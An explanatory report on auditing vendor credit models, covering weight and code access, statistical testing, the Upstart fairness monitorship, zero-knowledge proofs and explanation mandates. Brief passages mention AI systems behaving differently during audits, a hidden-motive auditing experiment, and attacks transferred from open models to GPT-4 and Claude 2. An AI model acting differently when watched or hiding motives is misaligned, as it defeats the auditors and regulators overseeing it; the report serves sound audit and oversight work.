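A bank that downloads a language model's published weights can keep the exact version it used, even if the developer later updates or retires the model. It can also train the model a little further to see whether this brings out harmful abilities that ordinary testing missed.

Published weights often come without the training data or a full account of how the developer built the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) therefore distinguishes access to weights from access to code, data and documentation, since each allows different checks. Suppose a validator tests an open model on 1,000 old loans from a public dataset, and it predicts 90% of the outcomes correctly. If the training text included that dataset, the model may have memorised the answers. The validator can't rule this out without knowing what was in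 the training text, and she can't read that from the weights, which are only billions of numbers.

Regulators have begun to ask for weights as well as code. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine source code, among other things, when it evaluates general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, draft rules would extend this to the weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The institute supports this change, which would apply to the large models that many banking products rely on but not to a vendor's boosted trees.

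### Why the code is often unavailable

Vendors keep their code secret mainly because a competitor could copy it. A bank's contract usually lets it use the software without seeing how it works, and a small lender has little power to negotiate better terms. EU data law limits how far trade secrecy can be used to deny applicants an explanation, but it doesn't entitle them to see the code.

Trade agreements can also restrict access to source code. The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, published in January 2026, forbids either side to demand source code from the other side's companies as a condition for importing, selling or using software. But regulators, courts and law enforcement can still require the code for an investigation, inspection or legal case, as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Bodies that officially assess whether products comply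 with the law can do the same. The ban also doesn't apply to contracts that companies negotiate freely.

A financial supervisor in Singapore could therefore probably still examine the code of a European credit model. Unless the government had given it official powers, a private auditor or consumer group couldn't rely on the exception for regulators and would need the vendor's consent. The agreement is more likely to block a general law that makes every vendor hand over its code before selling anything.

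Other agreements differ in what they protect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as quoted by KEI, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warns that it is unclear how far such clauses extend to training data, algorithms and the interfaces through which auditors send test cases. A model's weights probably aren't source code in the ordinary sense, since nobody writes them, but a vendor could argue that they are.

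Critics doubt that the exceptions are enough. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, says they allow access only in theory. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the agreement limits India's ability to examine European AI systems, while the EU keeps its own powers under the AI Act. The Indian central bank's draft guidance asks for documentation and audit rights rather than source code, so it may not conflict with the agreement, but an auditor who needed the code could have difficulty getting it.

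The US government has changed its position on source code secrecy in trade agreements more than once. Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* describes how the Biden administration withdrew support for a secrecy proposal that the first Trump administration had made. The second Trump administration has since concluded ten binding trade agreements with digital provisions. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from a technology industry association, lists source code disclosure among the main barriers to digital trade.

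### Google's case for testing instead

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance. Its example was testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Google was partly right. A bank should run a trained model on thousands of loans to find out how often it wrongly predicts default, because the code doesn't contain the answer. Testing could also have exposed Earnest's immigration rule if someone had submitted two applications that differed only in immigration status.

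Reading source code can reveal a rule that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a programmer adds a line that refuses everyone from one zip code out of 40,000. A tester who tries 1,000 zip codes at random has a 2.5% chance of including that one, but a reviewer could find the line in minutes. Testing also reveals little about why a program treats two people differently, as Kroll and colleagues point out. The cause could be a deliberate exception or a rule that is very sensitive to small changes.

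Examiners can also both read the code and test the model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the code and documentation, partly because these help auditors design better tests. Casper and colleagues also argue more broadly for access to a model's internal workings.

As a compromise, Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and if testing and documents have proved insufficient. In *Digital simplification package* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, asked the EU to remove the Act's source code provisions, and it objected to them again in *AI omnibus* (2026). Since authorities must already try other methods first, removing the power would matter most when those methods had failed.

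## What testing from outside can establish about a vendor's model

A bank that can't see a vendor's source code can still run the model on any application, real or invented, and record the result. With enough applications, the bank can find out how often the model is wrong about people like its own customers and whether it treats two groups differently. The bank will learn much less about rare failures, or about why the model behaves as it does.

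### Testing on loans the bank has already made

In back-testing, the bank runs the vendor's model on past applications, as they stood at the time, and compares the estimates with what happened. In the earlier example, 1,000 loans with an estimated default risk of 8% should produce about 80 defaults. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 8.6. About 95% of the time, the number will be within two standard deviations of 80, or between 63 and 97. The 130 defaults in that example are far outside this range. With 90 defaults, the true risk could easily be 8% or 9%, and the bank needs more loans to tell which. In a recession, many borrowers default together, so the real range is wider than the one calculated here.

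A vendor that trains on credit bureau records may have used the same loans the bank is testing with, so the bank should ask when the training data ends and test the model on later loans.

The bank can also run its old scorecard on the same loans as a benchmark. Only the loans on which the two models disagree help the bank choose between them. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 loans, and the vendor's model is right on 340 of them and the scorecard on 260. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The bank should also compare how much money it would make or lose with each model, because in the loan example a default costs nine times what a good loan earns.

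Vendors publish their own benchmarks. Upstart, an American company that supplies credit models to banks, compared its model with a more traditional one that used criteria such as credit scores. According to Upstart's Nathaniel Hoopes, its model could approve 101% more applicants in 2023, at interest rates 38% lower. But Upstart chose the comparison model, and approving more people at lower rates is an improvement only if enough of them repay.

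### Changing the application

The bank can test how a single factor affects the model by adding a late payment to each of 1,000 real applications and checking whether anyone's estimated risk falls. It can test every other input, such as card use and income, the same way. This test is easy to run and catches obvious faults, but it can miss faults that appear only when two factors change together, and a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs. Some altered applications also describe people who can't exist, such as someone whose income has doubled but whose debt-to-income ratio is still based on her old income.

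To test for discrimination, the bank can use matched pairs of applications that differ only in a racially associated name, as researchers have done with language models. If the model uses boosted trees, a single pair with different scores proves that the name affects the score. A language model's answers vary even when the application stays the same, so the bank has to compare results across many pairs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions, and the model rejects only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 42 of them and only the other applicant in 18. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

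Testing with pairs takes fewer applications because everything else about the two applicants is the same. In this example, a bank would need about 800 pairs to have a good chance of detecting the gap of 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 6,600 people in each group if it used separate groups of real applicants. However, pairs can't reveal that a model penalises a type of shop used mostly by Black customers, because both applications list the same shop. The bank has to compare real groups to find that kind of penalty.

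### How many cases a test needs

The number of real applicants the bank needs depends mainly on the size of the gap it wants to detect. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80% chance of noticing a gap that exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number needed in each group is then roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 7.84 comes from the two levels of risk. For rates of 60% and 54%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,060.

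| Approval rates | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 380 |
| 60% and 54% | 1,060 |
| 60% and 57% | 4,200 |
| 60% and 59% | 38,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A small lender with 300 Black applicants a year could therefore treat them noticeably worse for several years before anyone could prove it from the lender's own figures.

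A different calculation applies to failures that should never happen, such as a language model that reads someone else's income from a bank statement. Suppose the bank runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under that would still mean about ten failures among 10,000 applicants. Testing 100 versions each of 30 files wouldn't count as 3,000 independent tests, because a fault that none of the 30 files triggers would stay hidden.

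The result also holds only for cases like those tested. If all 3,000 files came from salaried employees, it doesn't show how well the model handles applications from people who run their own businesses. The bank should therefore add stress cases, which are deliberately unusual. These might include an applicant with no borrowing history, a statement in a foreign currency, or a set of applications with incomes cut by a fifth to imitate a recession. Stress cases can expose a fault, but the model's failure rate on them isn't an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

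### Detecting an update

The bank's results apply only to the version it tested. To detect an unannounced update, it can rerun the same 500 applications every week. With boosted trees, a different score for any application means that something in the system has changed. With a language model, the bank first has to measure how much the results normally vary. If about ten of the 500 recommendations usually differ from the week before, and this week 30 do, the vendor has probably changed the model.

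A fixed set of test files can miss updates that affect few applicants. If an update affects 1% of applicants, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 randomly chosen files will show it. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 39%. Requiring the vendor to give notice is safer. The CFPB once required Upstart to tell it about significant changes to its model before making them, and to regularly supply documentation and performance reports.

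### Applicants whose race or repayment nobody knows

A bank that wants to compare approval rates by race usually has to estimate each applicant's race. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), a civil rights law firm's report on its tests of Upstart's model, describes a common method. Software estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group, based on the racial makeup of her neighbourhood and of people who share her surname. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. The firm didn't test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because the estimates for them weren't reliable enough.

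Errors in these estimates can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 20% of the people counted as Black are white, and 5% of those counted as white are Black. If the true approval rates are 54% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, the bank will measure about 55.2% and 59.7%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, and the bank needs about 1,900 applicants in each group, instead of 1,060, to detect it. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The software tends to count Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white, and if they have higher incomes than other Black applicants, leaving them out of the Black group lowers its measured approval rate.

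The bank's lack of repayment data on people it refused is a serious problem when it wants to replace its model. If Upstart's model approves 101% more people than a traditional model, the traditional model would refuse more than half of the people Upstart's approves. A bank that has used the traditional model has never lent to them, so it can't back-test the vendor's main selling point. Credit bureau records may show how some of them repaid other lenders. Otherwise, the bank has to lend to a sample of them and wait to see who repays. With 500 such loans and a default rate of 20%, it would know the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, but it would lose $500,000 in the process, based on the figures in the loan example.

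### What outside access misses

Casper and colleagues argue that outside access isn't enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system. A tester can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but without further assumptions, no number of passed tests can prove that none exist. She has to guess which inputs matter, and her results depend on those guesses. She also can't examine parts of the system separately. If a vendor filters out a language model's offensive replies, she can't tell whether the good behaviour comes from the model or the filter. When she finds a fault, she learns little about its cause, so the vendor may correct her examples and leave the fault in place. A system may also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use.

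A tester with inside access can search for failures more systematically. In a neural network, she can calculate how a small change in each input would move the output, then make the changes that move it towards a failure. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. Boosted trees don't allow this calculation, but the tester could list every point where a score can change. The 300 trees in the loan example contain 2,100 yes/no tests, and the score can change only where the answer to one of them changes.

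Inside access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a tester can't work out the user's politics from the model's internal computations, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than sample conversations that show none. A tester could look for information about an applicant's race in the same way.

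Development records can help a bank choose its tests, as Casper and colleagues point out. If the vendor has already tested its model thoroughly on salaried employees, the bank can concentrate on the self-employed. If the bank can see which loans the vendor trained on, it can choose others for its back-test. Records can also show whether the vendor knew about a fault and how it responded.

Research since 2024 only partly supports the argument. In Anthropic's experiment, inside access helped automated auditors find a hidden motive, but they still usually failed. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, the models' recommendations showed no bias, but an auditor who looked only at the internal evidence about race could have raised a false alarm.

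Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite is also about tricking image and language models into failing. A bank that buys a credit model is mostly concerned with ordinary applicants, and outside tests with enough cases measure average errors and approval gaps well. The bank would probably gain more from development records than from the model's weights. It would also gain from seeing the model's score, not just its decision, because a matched pair of applicants can then reveal a difference even when both are well above the cut-off.

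### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart gave an independent monitor more access to its model than outside testers have. The model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and Upstart uses the predictions to set an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart refuses the applicant. The model uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving minority students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings.

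Before any testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group would, on average, count the same as others. The centre and a civil rights organisation then agreed with Upstart on an audit, with Relman Colfax as the monitor. The terms are in the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020):

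| Subject | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Access | Upstart provides the data needed for the tests, but source code only if the monitor finds it reasonably necessary |
| Cost | Upstart pays up to $1.75 million, and payment can't depend on the findings |
| Publication | The monitor has the final say on its reports but can't publish Upstart's specific test results |
| Changes | Upstart adopts the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time |
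| Lawsuits | The two groups won't sue Upstart for lending discrimination unless it refuses a recommendation or otherwise breaks the agreement |

The monitor built a copy of Upstart's model and used it to look for fairer versions. It then retrained promising versions in Upstart's own systems to check whether the results held. Upstart supplied the estimates of applicants' race. In one set of tests, the inputs had generic labels, so the monitor didn't fully know what each one represented.

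To compare approvals, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. It investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90, which is the ratio of a 54% approval rate to a 60% one. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later, though the public reports don't give the figure. Some groups also received higher interest rates, but the differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) overstates this pricing result by saying that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

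The monitor also trained simpler models to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's inputs, to check whether any input acted as a proxy for race. On a scale where 1 is perfect, two of these models scored 0.495 and 0.480, compared with 0.434 for guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. No single input strongly predicted race, but the monitor couldn't rule out that Upstart's model combined several inputs into a proxy. An examiner with full access to the model's internals could have looked for such combinations directly.

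### The dispute over a fairer model

Because Black applicants' approval ratio was low, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would serve the same business purpose with a smaller gap. It tried many combinations of inputs, retrained the model on each, and measured the results with Upstart's own error score. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) concentrates on two candidates:

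| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, while the lenders and investors who fund the loans might have earned less. The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage. Model 2 was practically as good as the existing model at predicting defaults alone. None of the models had been trained on data from applicants Upstart had refused, so all of them could repeat a past mistake about a group of safe borrowers.

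The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended a method for judging future alternatives, and Upstart objected to it. An invented example shows the disagreement. Both sides test a model by dividing past loans into parts and measuring its error on each:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
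|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 80 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 105 | 125 | 95 | 115 | 85 | 105 |

Upstart compares the two models on each part. The alternative's error is 5 points higher every time, so it is clearly less accurate. The monitor instead looks at how much the existing model's error varies from part to part. In this example, that model's average error is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so an alternative with an average error of 105 falls within the range and counts as good enough. In Upstart's case, the range was 10 points either way, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 didn't.

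Upstart's method is better for finding out whether an alternative model is less accurate. The monitor wanted to decide whether the difference matters in practice, which is reasonable, but its range is an awkward measure of that because it depends on how much testing a company does. Relman Colfax calculated that the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with 15 measurements instead of five. A company that took more measurements could therefore reject more of the fairer models.

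The monitor also had some evidence that small differences in accuracy shrink over time. It trained two models mostly on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The second result may be too favourable to the fairer model, because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove from it.

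Some lenders avoid the problem by setting a limit in advance. They might accept an alternative model if a standard measure of accuracy falls by no more than 5%, the same decline they would tolerate in an ageing model before rebuilding it. Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy or profit to give up for a smaller gap, because a statistical test can't determine that.

The two sides never agreed. Relman Colfax warned in its final report (2024) that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to be exactly as accurate as the existing one, because they had already tuned the existing one for accuracy. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for unequal results before every update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It has also developed its own method of reducing gaps, which it plans to use mainly when a ratio is below 0.80. The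 monitor didn't validate this method.

A vendor has less legal reason to accept such a monitor now that the CFPB's 2026 rule has removed disparate impact, the legal basis for the search, from Regulation B. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Upstart had also offered to set up a special purpose credit program, which lets lenders give better terms to disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two groups declined to endorse the offer. Cooley notes that the 2026 rule also adds restrictions on these programs.

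### Audit rights and examination on the vendor's premises

The monitorship produced useful findings without publishing Upstart's trade secrets, but few lenders could set up a similar arrangement. A small bank can't spend $1.75 million on one model, and it has less influence over a vendor than two national organisations that might sue. Relman Colfax also found that protecting confidential information made the tests much slower and more laborious than a company's internal tests. Under India's draft guidance, firms should get audit rights in their contracts. US guidance allows for vendors withholding their code and data, so an American bank has to negotiate access.

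Banks that buy the same model could share the cost of an audit, but each would still have to test its own settings. Upstart's lenders, for example, choose their own maximum interest rates. A lender with a low maximum refuses more people, so unequal treatment may appear in its approvals. The same model may instead produce a gap in prices at a lender with a high maximum, which approves more people but charges some of them more.

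A vendor that fears leaks could let auditors examine the model on its premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also work with secret information, under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Alternatively, the vendor could give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real model. Some results could still help an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

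This should work well for boosted trees, because an auditor can copy the model's 2,400 numbers onto an ordinary laptop that never leaves the building and run millions of test cases overnight. It is harder when a vendor has built its product on another company's language model. The vendor itself may have only outside access to that model, in which case a right to inspect the vendor's systems won't give the bank access to the weights.

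### Certificates

A bank that can't examine a model may have to rely on someone else's assessment. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to show that the systems comply with the Act before selling them. Verma and colleagues explain that independent organisations called notified bodies assess some systems by checking documents, risk management and test results. But under Article 43 of the Act, developers of credit models can assess their own compliance. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

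A bank may not learn much from even an independent certificate, because AI auditing lacks standard measures and tools, and two certified models could have passed very different tests. A certificate would be more useful if it included the exact model version, a description of the people in the test data, and the error rates for each group. The bank could then repeat a few of the tests and compare the results.

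### Cryptographic proof

A vendor could supply one version of a model for testing and another to customers. Zero-knowledge proofs could expose this, because they can show that a particular model produced a given result while keeping the model secret. However, they take a lot of computing for a large language model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, an existing proof method, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Producing a 183-kilobyte proof for one run took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Proving 10,000 loan recommendations would take one machine 45 days, even if each needed only one run. GPT-3 had 25 times as many weights, so one proof would take almost three hours if the time rises in proportion.

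The paper's own method is much faster. The vendor first commits to every number in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds. It then reveals the numbers along a path through the network, and the bank can check them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes some of the model's weights. A vendor that guards its weights might object, especially if many customers could request proofs and combine them.

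With *NanoZK* (2026), a vendor proves each layer's computation in a language model separately, which lets many machines work on the proofs at once. The proofs take up about 7 kilobytes per layer for layers up to 768 numbers wide, but the layers in Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide.

A bank may not need a proof for every decision. Suppose the vendor commits to all 10,000 recommendations, and the bank then picks 100 at random and asks for proofs. Generating those proofs with zkLLM would take about 11 hours on one machine. If the vendor had secretly used another model for 5% of applicants, the bank would have a 99% chance of catching it.

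Proofs about training, which could show that a vendor trained its model by the method it described, are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, but it estimates the total times by measuring individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. When other users were sharing the hardware, the same work could take up to 70 times as long.

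A vendor can prove which model it used even if the model is bad, so the proof is most useful to a bank that has already tested the model. If the bank has run 3,000 files through one version and a refused applicant later complains, the bank can use the proof to show that the same version assessed her.

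## Do explanation mandates reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Opponents of explanation mandates often treat three separate claims as one: that mandates cost money, make models less accurate, and don't reduce harm. The evidence differs for each claim and depends on what a mandate requires. A US lender that must give reasons for every refusal can still use boosted trees, but a bank in the United Arab Emirates might have to give them up because it can't use a purchased method it doesn't fully understand.

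### The cost of compliance

Most of the expense of refusal letters is staff time. In July 2025, Federal Reserve examiners reported that lenders often failed to give specific enough reasons (Today's General Counsel, *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls*, 2025). The examiners suggested that lenders document their reasons, train underwriters, test updates to the software that produces the letters, and have a second person review every letter (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025).

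As a hypothetical example, suppose a second review of each refusal letter takes five minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so each letter costs $5 to check. If software and training cost another $50,000 a year, a lender with 10,000 refusals a year pays $10 a letter, while a lender with 500 pays $105.

Two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act do not separate the cost of explaining decisions from the cost of checking data, keeping records and supervising the system. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000. A firm using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the law loosened, put the cost for a small firm at up to €400,000. Much of the difference came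 from the cost of setting up a quality management system, which some firms already have. Both organizations had an incentive to choose assumptions that supported their position on the law.

### How much accuracy a readable model loses

A mandate reduces accuracy only if it pushes lenders towards models that predict worse. Rudin argues that readable models often predict as well as black boxes, and the result of a 2018 contest supports her argument. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each borrower. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments, then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read. It did about as well as the black boxes, and FICO gave the team a special award.

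A newer study, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), found that a neural network predicted defaults clearly better than logistic regression, the standard method behind scorecards. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The neural network had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734 for logistic regression.

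AUC is the probability that, given one randomly chosen borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, a model rates the defaulter as the greater risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the neural network would rank 792 correctly and the logistic regression 734.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,520 of them would default, and the bank lends to the 7,000 its model rates safest. If the risk scores of defaulters and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, the bank would lend to about 635 defaulters using the logistic regression and about 510 using the neural network. Under the terms of the first loan example, replacing a defaulter with someone who repays is worth $10,000, so the bank would earn about $1.25 million more with the neural network. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but that gain is many times larger than the hypothetical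 cost of the letters.

The readable model was also unfair. It received no sensitive facts about applicants, yet it approved applicants from a marginalised ethnic and economic group at only 0.67 times the rate for others. Even among people who would have repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. The neural network's approval ratio was worse, at 0.58.

Alcarva then adjusted the training to narrow the gap. One adjusted version had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. It was fairer and more accurate than the plain logistic regression, which a lender might have chosen for its customers' sake because it is readable.

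However, logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models. An additive model, which gives each factor its own curve instead of a straight line, can often predict better and still be shown in a few charts. The study's gap of 0.058 may therefore overstate what lenders would lose if regulators required readable models. It may also understate the loss, because experts had already summarized each borrower's history in FICO's data as 23 useful facts, which left less room for a complex model to improve predictions.

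### When limiting lenders to simple models backfires

Laura Blattner, who also worked on FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools, examines the choice between simple and complex models from the regulator's side in *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021). The paper describes a lender that wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible and a regulator that has a slightly different goal, such as a smaller gap between groups or fewer losses in a recession. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, a linear formula that approximates the model's scores from a few factors.

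The regulator can choose between two rules. It can require full transparency, which here means allowing only models simple enough for the summary to describe completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary matches the numbers the regulator sets. Under this looser rule, the lender follows the regulator's preferences on the factors in the summary and its own on everything else.

The paper proves that, if the two sides want different scores for the same people, the regulator should allow complex models exactly when:

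smallest average of (L − R − summary)² < smallest average of (R − simple model)²

Here L is the score the lender would ideally give an applicant, and R is the score the regulator would prefer. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the best summary misses. The right side is how far the best simple model falls short of what the regulator wants. If that shortfall is 12, the regulator should allow complex models when the summary misses 3 units of the disagreement, and insist on simple ones when it misses 15.

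The choice of factors in the summary also matters. Many explanation tools pick the factors that best describe the model as a whole, but the regulator does better with those that best describe the disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, having a home equity credit line is a good sign when the economy is healthy and a bad sign in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions should ask how the model treats credit lines. A summary based on past defaults might describe the model better overall without showing this.

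Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 factors, and the simple ones were linear formulas with five. Each model approved people whose estimated chance of repaying was at least 85%. The regulator in this test wanted to treat minority and other applicants more equally:

| Rule | Gap in approval rates | Prediction error |
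|---|---|---|
| Lender chooses freely | 4.6 points | 0.093 |
| Lender must use a simple model | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at the gap | Almost none | 0.103 |

The simple model did narrow the gap, but a complex model under either kind of summary narrowed it further and predicted better.

A second test, about recessions, shows that a simple model leads to worse lending decisions. In good economic conditions, the lender's unrestricted model approved 53.4% of the people who would default and 89.7% of those who would repay. The simple model approved 63.2% and 88.2%. Among 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom would default, a lender using the simple model would make 98 more bad loans and about 130 fewer good ones. Under the terms of the loan example, this would cost the bank about $1 million.

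These results depend on strong assumptions. The regulator in the theory knows the data on borrowers as well as the lender does, knows what the lender wants, and can enforce its numbers exactly. The recession test assumes that everyone in a sample of 50,000 recently refused applicants would default in a bad economy and that none would in a good one. The simple models had only five factors, and many real scorecards have more, but the main results held when the summaries used ten factors.

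The paper is good evidence against banning complex credit models. It provides much less evidence about refusal letters, because its explanations go to a regulator and describe how a model scores thousands of people. This is closer to outside testing than to telling an applicant why she didn't get a loan. The approach also works only if the regulator wants to close the gap, which US federal credit rules no longer require lenders to do.

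### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Under the AI Act, lenders will have to be able to interpret a credit model's output, partly so that staff can oversee the model. The requirement reduces harm only if explanations help people notice when the model is wrong, and in most experiments so far they haven't.

In the best-known experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Everyone received the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two factors or eight. People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely than the others to follow the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, though doing so would have improved their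 estimates.

The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since the difference essentially disappeared when they flagged the apartment as unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had written down their own estimate before seeing the model's. A bank could cheaply do both by flagging odd applications and asking underwriters for their own view before showing them the model's output.

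Results from newer experiments are mostly similar. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people new to AI who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They switched almost as often, 73.3% of the time, when they were right and the AI was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found that explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, explanations would lead to about four more correct decisions and almost no additional mistakes. But the gain comes from people trusting the AI more, so it depends on how accurate the AI is. Explanations don't help a bank that relies on its staff to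 catch the AI's errors in the other ten cases.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each approve or refuse eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction plus one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that listed the important factors, as Shapley values do, didn't significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations did better in an unplanned follow-up analysis, although people found them harder to understand. With 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

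Nearly all the participants in the loan experiment had little lending experience, and the apartment experiments also used laypeople. Trained underwriters might use explanations better, but banks can't assume so. A bank that tests its reviewers with planted errors could find out by showing them explanations for only some of the files.

### Whether refusal letters help applicants

When the CFPB issued its guidance on AI and refusal notices, it said that telling people the reasons for a refusal improves their chances of getting credit later and protects them from illegal discrimination, as quoted in the financial technology newsletter Fintech Takes. That is plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested whether such notices help the people who receive them.

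The nearest evidence comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who were told in messages that they could look up their FICO score made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. This suggests that people sometimes act on information about their credit even when it comes without reasons. But these people already had loans, and a refused applicant may have less money to act with.

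Explanations may also fail to inform the people who receive them. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* describes an October 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders, nearly two-thirds of whom had little or no understanding of how card companies decide whether to raise a limit. US lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse to raise one, although many of the people surveyed may never have asked for an increase. In *The explanation dialogues*, even legal specialists found explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and short of information, but the study collected only nine questionnaires and six interviews.

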